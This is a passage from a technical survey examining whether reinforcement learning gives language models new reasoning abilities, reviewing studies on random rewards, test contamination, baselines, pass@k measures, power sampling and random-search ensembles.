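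These models now get close to full marks on the tests that made o1 and R1-Zero famous. In results Tang and colleagues had collected by mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 98.3% of the 2026 AIME, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 95.7%. Newer models have since replaced all three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports advances in coding and in novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

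Outsiders can't tell how much of this is due to RL, because developers change several things between one model and the next. Meta rebuilt its pretraining for Muse Spark and says it can now match its previous model's abilities with less than a tenth of the computation. Muse Spark's best published results also use several agents working in parallel. *Life After Llama*, an article about the model, lists its size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. GPT-5.5 scores 91.4% on IMOAnswerBench, while the trillion-parameter Ring model scores 75.5% at best. That lead could come from better RL, better pretraining or imitation of other models' solutions.

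R1-Zero and Ring-Zero allow firmer conclusions because their developers published what they started from and, at least at first, trained the base model with RL alone. Crediting RL with a particular ability of GPT-6 Astra would require testing the same model just before its RL began, and OpenAI's account of its training includes no results from such a test.

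## Whether higher scores mean better reasoning

RL raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME by about 62 points. Such a rise shows better reasoning only if nothing else could have produced it. A model can also score higher by learning to put its answer where the grading program reads it, by recalling test problems from its pretraining data, or by luck on a small test. Yin and colleagues found few formatting errors in their experiment, but these errors have been a much larger problem for other models.

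### Random and wrong rewards

If RL teaches a model to reason, it should matter which answers earn the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
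| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | A particular wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, on the toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

The wrong and random rewards almost never helped models from other families. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

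Wrong labels may still carry some information, since many are close to the right answer and so reward mostly sound work. Coin tosses carry none. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula that makes the difference clear. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, both at random, the average training signal shrinks by the factor

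J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.2, where J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. In one study the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A checker that guesses at random has J = 0, so training should move the model in no consistent direction.

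Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. With random rewards, the rule on average pushes the probability slightly back up after it falls by more than 20%, and slightly back down after it rises by more than 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule can push it in either direction. Over many updates, the model does more of what it was already confident in doing.

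One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so correct rewards seem to have done more than reinforce this habit.

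The clipping explanation is disputed. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal of its own. They found that it makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone does not raise scores. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

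The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the Qwen gain with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, random rewards barely helped on one mathematics test and lowered the score on another. For a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut the GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. Strengthening a model's existing habits evidently helps only when those habits suit the test. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues themselves write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any genuine improvement in capability.

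### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward but trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only one problem, repeated to fill every batch. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with a training set of 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

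One of the problems that worked well for training asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The solver has to find a constant, 1/256, and then the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model already gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. The answer key had 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. Accuracy on the training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but the average test score rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,400 or so. By the end, the model's reasoning on the training problem had become multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

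Training on a problem about a sail raised scores in every branch of MATH500, including geometry and number theory, which the problem cannot teach, so the training must have changed something general. Wang and colleagues found that correcting the answer format may explain most of the gain for some training problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set. They also raised scores by 27.4 points without rewarding answers, just by training the model to vary its output more. Still, some problems, including the one about the sail, produced gains beyond those from formatting.

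Wang and colleagues also saw improvements in a small Llama model, but when Shao and colleagues tried the method on a wider range of models, it often failed outside the Qwen family. The 73.6% result shows how little information this model needed to reach that score. It does not show that one problem is enough for RL in general, and a larger set might still teach more to a model that starts without the relevant skills.

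### Problems the model had already seen

MATH500 consists of published problems, and a model trained on them with their solutions may need little help to recall the answers. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

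| Test | Missing text reproduced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% |
| AMC | 42.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% |

The model came out in 2024, before the last two tests existed. The gains from uninformative rewards also shrank on new problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, correct rewards clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

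For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that needed five or ten steps. Long decimal answers almost never match exactly, so they gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the true one, the reward is essentially

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that gives partial credit for close answers. An answer of 10.1 earns 0.945 when the true answer is 10. The model improved steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 of its answers from before this training. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that random rewards had succeeded on other tests because the pretraining data contained the test problems.

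*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with a newer model. Qwen3-8B also scored higher after training with wrong rewards and showed signs of having memorised test problems, though these were weaker. Llama and OLMo models showed neither effect.

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic. They took one saved copy of OLMo 2 from the end of the main stage of pretraining and another from shortly after the developers had switched to more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must lie in what each copy had already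 learned. This also counts against explaining the gains solely by how many wrong answers are rewarded by chance.

In this experiment, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain across that set of 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, which is information the random rewards were meant to exclude.

### Baselines and answer formats

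A gain also depends on the score before training. Researchers usually put each question in a template, fixed text that marks the question and tells the model how to answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored anywhere from 0% to 69% on MATH500 before RL, depending on the template. The table lists their results beside the scores that Shao and colleagues reached with RL.

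| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, DeepSeek-R1's template | 0% |
| Untrained, Qwen's own template | 50.6% |
| Untrained, four solved examples | 61.6% |
| Untrained, question only | 69.0% |
| After RL with random rewards | 70.8% |
| After RL with correct rewards | 78.5% |

The gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 2, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to about 10, when both are measured against the best untrained score. These figures are approximate because the two teams used somewhat different settings. The one-example result also shrinks, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 61.8% on MATH500 when it gets only the question, well above that experiment's starting score of 36.0%.

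Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a prompt template unfamiliar to the model. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with each of three prompt formats. With suitable training problems, all three runs ended at an average of about 40% on five tests. The starting averages were 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, so the same final score could look like a gain of 32, 16 or 7 points. They say the template destroys an ability that RL then reconstructs.

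Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on RL, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study, against official and standardised scores. Most of the papers substantially understated the starting model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under proper settings. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

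This criticism removes much of the evidence that RL improved reasoning in these particular models. RL is still useful, because a model that answers well under any template is more convenient than one that needs a particular prompt.

### Noise in small tests

The AIME has 15 questions, and researchers usually combine the year's two papers into a test of 30, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each question, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8.4 points. Two runs of the same model would differ by at least ten points nearly half the time.

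Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that changing only the random seed moved small models' scores on the 2024 AIME by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. They then retested published models using templates and settings suited to each, averaging ten runs on the AIME and three on MATH500. The table shows scores before and after RL for five of these models.

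| RL-trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% | 84.9% → 85.1% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% | 64.3% → 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
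| Open Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |

Open-RS1's reported gains of 10–15 points on several tests disappeared on retesting. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on the older tests but not on the 2025 AIME, as one would expect if RL had partly helped the models recall familiar problems. However, the 2025 scores are so low that a small real gain would be hard to see. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner-Zero improved on both the older tests and the 2025 AIME.

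Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most RL training on distilled models brought no meaningful gain and that there was still no reliable training recipe. That was a fair conclusion about small open models in early 2025, but their results provide little evidence about the much longer training runs developers have done since.

### Results that pass a stricter test

A convincing experiment needs models from several families and problems written after their pretraining ended. It also needs enough questions and repeated runs to rule out luck, and a starting score measured with the prompt and settings that suit the model before reinforcement learning. A comparison run with random rewards also helps, because it shows how much of the gain doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers.

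The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to meeting the requirements. The problems were new, the comparison included random and reversed rewards, and only correct rewards reliably helped either Qwen or Llama. However, after reinforcement learning, Llama never beat the best of 16 answers it gave before, and long sums are a narrow kind of reasoning. Open Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR meet the requirements for new problems, repeated runs and a tuned baseline, but both were trained from Qwen models.

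DeepSeek-R1-Zero adds evidence from a different model family, and its 62-point gain on the 2024 AIME is far too large to be noise, but the starting score is a weak point. Liu and colleagues found that the base model, given a bare question, was the least likely of those they tested to answer it, so some of the gain may reflect learning to answer at all. The AIME problems had also been public for months when DeepSeek released the base model, and could have been in its training data. The language of R1-Zero's "aha moment" was not new, because the base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any RL.

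AlphaProof's results avoid most of these difficulties. The 2024 Olympiad problems were new and Lean checked the proofs, so AlphaProof could not have solved the problems just by memorising answers or improving its format.

Mao and colleagues report results for two OLMo 2 checkpoints on new arithmetic problems. Both started at 3.5%. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. RL can thus produce a large gain on unseen problems in a model outside the Qwen family, but the size of the gain depends on something in the base model that its first-attempt score does not measure.

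## Testing whether the base model could already solve the problems

Researchers test whether the base model could already solve the problems by giving it and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems that each model solves at least once. Scoring only the first attempt can miss problems that the base model solves rarely. If it already solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, RL may only have made that success more frequent.

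### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and calculate

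estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 3, it is 56/120, so the estimate is 53.3%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 48.8%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator above is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

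A model's reasoning boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once within a large, fixed number of attempts. The boundary depends on that number, the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens.

RL can raise a model's first-attempt score while shrinking the set of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after RL it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average first-attempt score rises from 10% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

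| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 96.6% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but from seven attempts onward the base model covers more problems.

### The experiments by Yue and colleagues

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared published RL-trained models with the same models before RL, and trained some of their own to compare algorithms.

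| Area | Models before RL | RL algorithms | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO and variants | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GRPO | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | MathVista, MathVision |
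| Comparison of algorithms | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax, DAPO | Omni-MATH, MATH500 |

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without solved examples. The maximum k was 1,024 on AIME and AMC and 128 on most of the other mathematics tests. The programming comparisons do not involve a true base model, because RL started from models that had already gone through instruction training or distillation.

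With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models led in every comparison. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. On AIME, two especially strong RL-trained models led by nearly 30 points at first but eventually fell behind. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the original never did, and the original solved four that the RL-trained model never did.

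The results from the team's own training runs are less uniform. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before RL and at three points during GRPO training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
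| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. In the comparison of algorithms, all six matched or beat the base model's 96.2% there, and three matched or slightly beat it on the Omni-MATH test problems. The clear loss came with longer training on the same 2,000 problems, and is related to how RL narrows a model's output. Part of the rise from 34.5% at k = 1 probably comes from learning the answer format, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH500 for this base model with settings that suited it.

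A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and this matters more as k grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME, the team first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had a correct chain for five of the six hard problems it had solved, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

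They also asked whether the RL-trained model's reasoning would surprise the base model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −average of log P(token, given the problem and all earlier tokens) )

On two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the answers the base model was most likely to give. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the reasoning paths already existed in the base model. But perplexity averages over every token, so a single decisive step barely changes it. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if that token had been certain.

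Distillation produced a different result. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from R1, and the distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities. Distillation had an advantage over RL in this comparison, however, because the distilled model learned from a far larger model that had itself gone through RL.

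Yue and colleagues concluded that "current training does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns", that RL makes a model find its existing correct paths more efficiently, and that it often narrows the set of problems the model can solve. Their explanation is that pretraining guides the model's attempts. Attempts that stray far from familiar text are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so RL keeps reinforcing what was already likely. They attributed this limit to current methods, not to RL itself, and thought that better exploration, larger training runs or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. In their conference slides, they reported the same pattern for Magistral Medium, a stronger model from June 2025, and concluded more cautiously that RL rarely expands the set of problems a model can solve,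 and that current RL in the open-source community may not yet have had its "AlphaGo moment".

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would solve about 64% of the problems on average, or 19 out of 30. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a high score at k = 1,024 on such a test is weak evidence of reasoning.

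Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought is correct too. If d of the n answers meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

If 10 of 1,000 answers are right but only one of those has a correct chain of thought, pass@100 is about 65%, while CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

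They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained version DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the pairs that Yue and colleagues had tested. To judge each chain, they ran an 8-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from a newer R1, several times. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which was too recent to be in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC, because the base model solved most problems correctly within a few tries. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems with free-form answers, RL brought no improvement.

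Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO makes correct chains of reasoning more common if they are more likely than flawed ones to end in the right answer. Rewarding answers reinforces useful habits such as rechecking in the same way. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the stricter score on the 2024 AIME improved within the first 20 steps. But even after the model had learned to answer easy training questions correctly almost every time, many of its chains still contained errors.

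This objection weakens the AIME results considerably, but it has limits. The judge is a small model trained on the output of an RL-trained reasoner, so it may favour that style of writing. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but only on selected problems. They also require a chain of reasoning to be complete, so a base model that reasons correctly but skips steps may fail. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues are evidence against the objection, but they cover few problems.

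It is also hard to say what counts as a correct chain of reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two base-model answers as examples of correct reasoning. One of them, to a problem about what the 900 residents of a town own, uses the right method but makes two addition errors, getting 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

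Programming mostly avoids this problem, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, which is their best reply to Wen and colleagues. But results vary here too. According to Wen and colleagues, the *AceReason-Nemotron* report (2025) found that RL improved pass@K for values of K up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

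### How much a large k can prove

A language model gives almost every possible text a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any proof, as would a program that picked tokens at random. Saying that a base model can solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which anyone with modest computing resources can run.

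That reply works only for the problems the base model solved, because a failure depends just as much on the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average still has a 43% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A problem that counts as solvable only after RL may therefore have been just out of the base model's reach or far beyond it, and the score is the same in both cases.

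This uncertainty affects the best-known evidence against Yue and colleagues. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained with RL for longer and on more kinds of task. They reported that the trained model solved problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had, and concluded that RL can discover solution paths the base model lacks. They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model had explored enough. As Wen and colleagues point out, *ProRL* also acknowledges a drop in pass@k. Its pass@k curves stop at 256 attempts.

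Steven Byrnes, who thinks that reasoning models owe most of their abilities to imitation, doubts that *ProRL* proved its conclusion. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the problem on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare to observe in an experiment. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, and the ability looks new on a graph of pass@k. Byrnes thinks it would be unreasonable to call this a new solution path, since the base model already took each step fairly often. He adds that he only skimmed the paper and remains open to its claim.

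Someone could reply that the ability that matters is solving the whole problem, which the base model could not do in practice. A model that would take longer than the age of the universe to find a 20-step proof is useless to an engineer who needs one. The disagreement is then about whether "ability" refers to whole solutions or to the steps in them, and measuring pass@k cannot settle that for any value of k.

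Researchers could, however, test whether Byrnes's description fits a particular case by giving the base model the correct steps so far and measuring how often it finds the next one. Suppose another base model gets 19 of the steps right 95% of the time but finds the remaining step only once in 10²⁰ attempts. The test would distinguish this model from the first, although pass@k would be just as close to zero for both. Here, RL would have had to supply a step that the model practically never took. RL could not have learned from the full problem in either case, because neither model would ever have produced a correct answer to reward. But the first model could have practised on shorter problems, since it would solve a three-step problem once in a thousand attempts. Researchers have used artificial tasks to test the separate question of whether combining familiar steps is itself a new skill.

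### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL only makes likely answers more likely, a suitable way of sampling from the base model should do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which gives each complete answer a probability proportional to

π(answer)^α

where π is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. They mostly used α = 4, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

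Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but only one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, with probability 0.4 and one continuation, or step B, with probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With α = 4, the power distribution begins with A 61% of the time, because the most likely complete answer begins there. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent does so only 16% of the time. The power distribution thus weights a step by the complete answers it can lead to, much as a search does.

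Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly, since that would require adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything from there. The program keeps the new version with probability

min( 1, [π(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [π(old)^α × q(new | old)] )

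where q is the probability of proposing one version given the other. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block. On MATH500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
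| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics, the subject of the RL training, and beat it in programming. It also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k did not level off early as GRPO's did. But low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. Two of the three models come from the Qwen2.5 family, whose scores rise even when RL uses random rewards. On the third, RL barely improved mathematics and made programming worse, so beating it there is little evidence of what successful RL does.

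The method also has a built-in weakness because it relies on the model's confidence and never checks an answer. In the prime-number problem, the model gives the correct answer, 77, with probability 0.2 and the wrong answer, 58, with probability 0.8. Power sampling with α = 4 cuts the chance of the correct answer to 0.4%, whereas RL with a checker would raise it. Power sampling can therefore replace RL only where the base model's most likely complete answers tend to be right.

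Later methods made the sampling require less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrated the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the original method on newer models and against stronger RL. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from RL for Qwen3-4B, 19% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are lower than the earlier result partly because the baseline already used a fairly low temperature. But Karan and Du's method recovered about 61% and 70% of the gain for the two Qwen2.5 models even when measured against low-temperature sampling. On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The sampler more often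 ended in repetition or ran out of space before giving an answer, so the failure may be partly due to the approximation rather than the power distribution itself.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the program inserted the RL-trained model's token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain, while forcing it to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places cut its accuracy by more than half. A separate run with more samples gave the following pass@k scores for Qwen3-4B.

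| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base and RL-trained models solve about the same number of problems at k = 256, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination solves more than the RL-trained model, and probably more than the base model, though chance could explain that second lead. The RL-trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its own pass@k does not reveal, because its outputs had also become less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that RL creates paths the base model could never take. The result does count against the idea that RL only favours what the base model already finds most likely, since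 the base model had not ranked the useful tokens first.

### Voting among randomly altered copies

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced RL with random search. They created up to 5,000 copies of a model, added a little random noise to each copy's parameters, tested the copies on 200 training problems, and used a vote among the best 50 to answer each new problem. With the same amount of training computation, this method mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on tests of mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 79.8% to 87.1%.

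The comparison favours the ensemble, which uses 50 answers per problem while the RL-trained models used one. When Gan and Isola applied the same 50-answer vote to the RL-trained models, the scores for PPO and GRPO rose to about 79% on the Countdown number game with an OLMo 3 model. In a separate demonstration on the same model and game, the random method reached 70% after about three minutes of training on 200 processors. Voting is not essential to the result, since a single copy of the Qwen model reached 84.3% on GSM8K after being fine-tuned on the ensemble's answers.

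Much of the improvement also came from better formatting. Under strict marking on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the gain came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. GRPO's gains likewise came from both sources.

The method depends more on the model's size than on its family. It worked on Llama and OLMo models as well as Qwen, but it failed on the very small GPT-2 and did not improve a network without pretraining. Gan and Isola measured the effect of size in the Qwen2.5 family. None of 500 random changes left the smallest model at least as good on GSM8K, compared with 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining a large model seems to leave many better versions close by, so one is easy to find. Because the method changes the model and needs correct answers to choose among the copies, it does not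 show that the unchanged base model could already solve the problems.

Changing the parameters may not be necessary. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the parameters fixed and added a fixed random bias to the model's scores for the next token. On reasoning tasks, this did about as well as changing the parameters, or better. Ordinary majority voting, with no selection of copies, fell behind mainly when the model was weak.

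## When reinforcement learning produces abilities the base model lacked

Public tests cannot show conclusively whether RL creates new abilities, partly because outsiders rarely know what a model's pretraining data contained. Several research groups have built artificial tasks to control what a model has learned before RL begins. In these experiments, RL sometimes takes a model from almost no success to reliable success, and sometimes changes nothing. The result depends largely on whether the model ever receives a reward during training.

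### Elicitation and creation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within fixed limits on sampling, optimisation and how far training may move it from its starting point. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours already in that set more reliable, and creates one if it adds behaviours that were outside the set. This is more practical than defining a new ability as an answer whose probability rises from zero, because a language model gives almost every text some probability.

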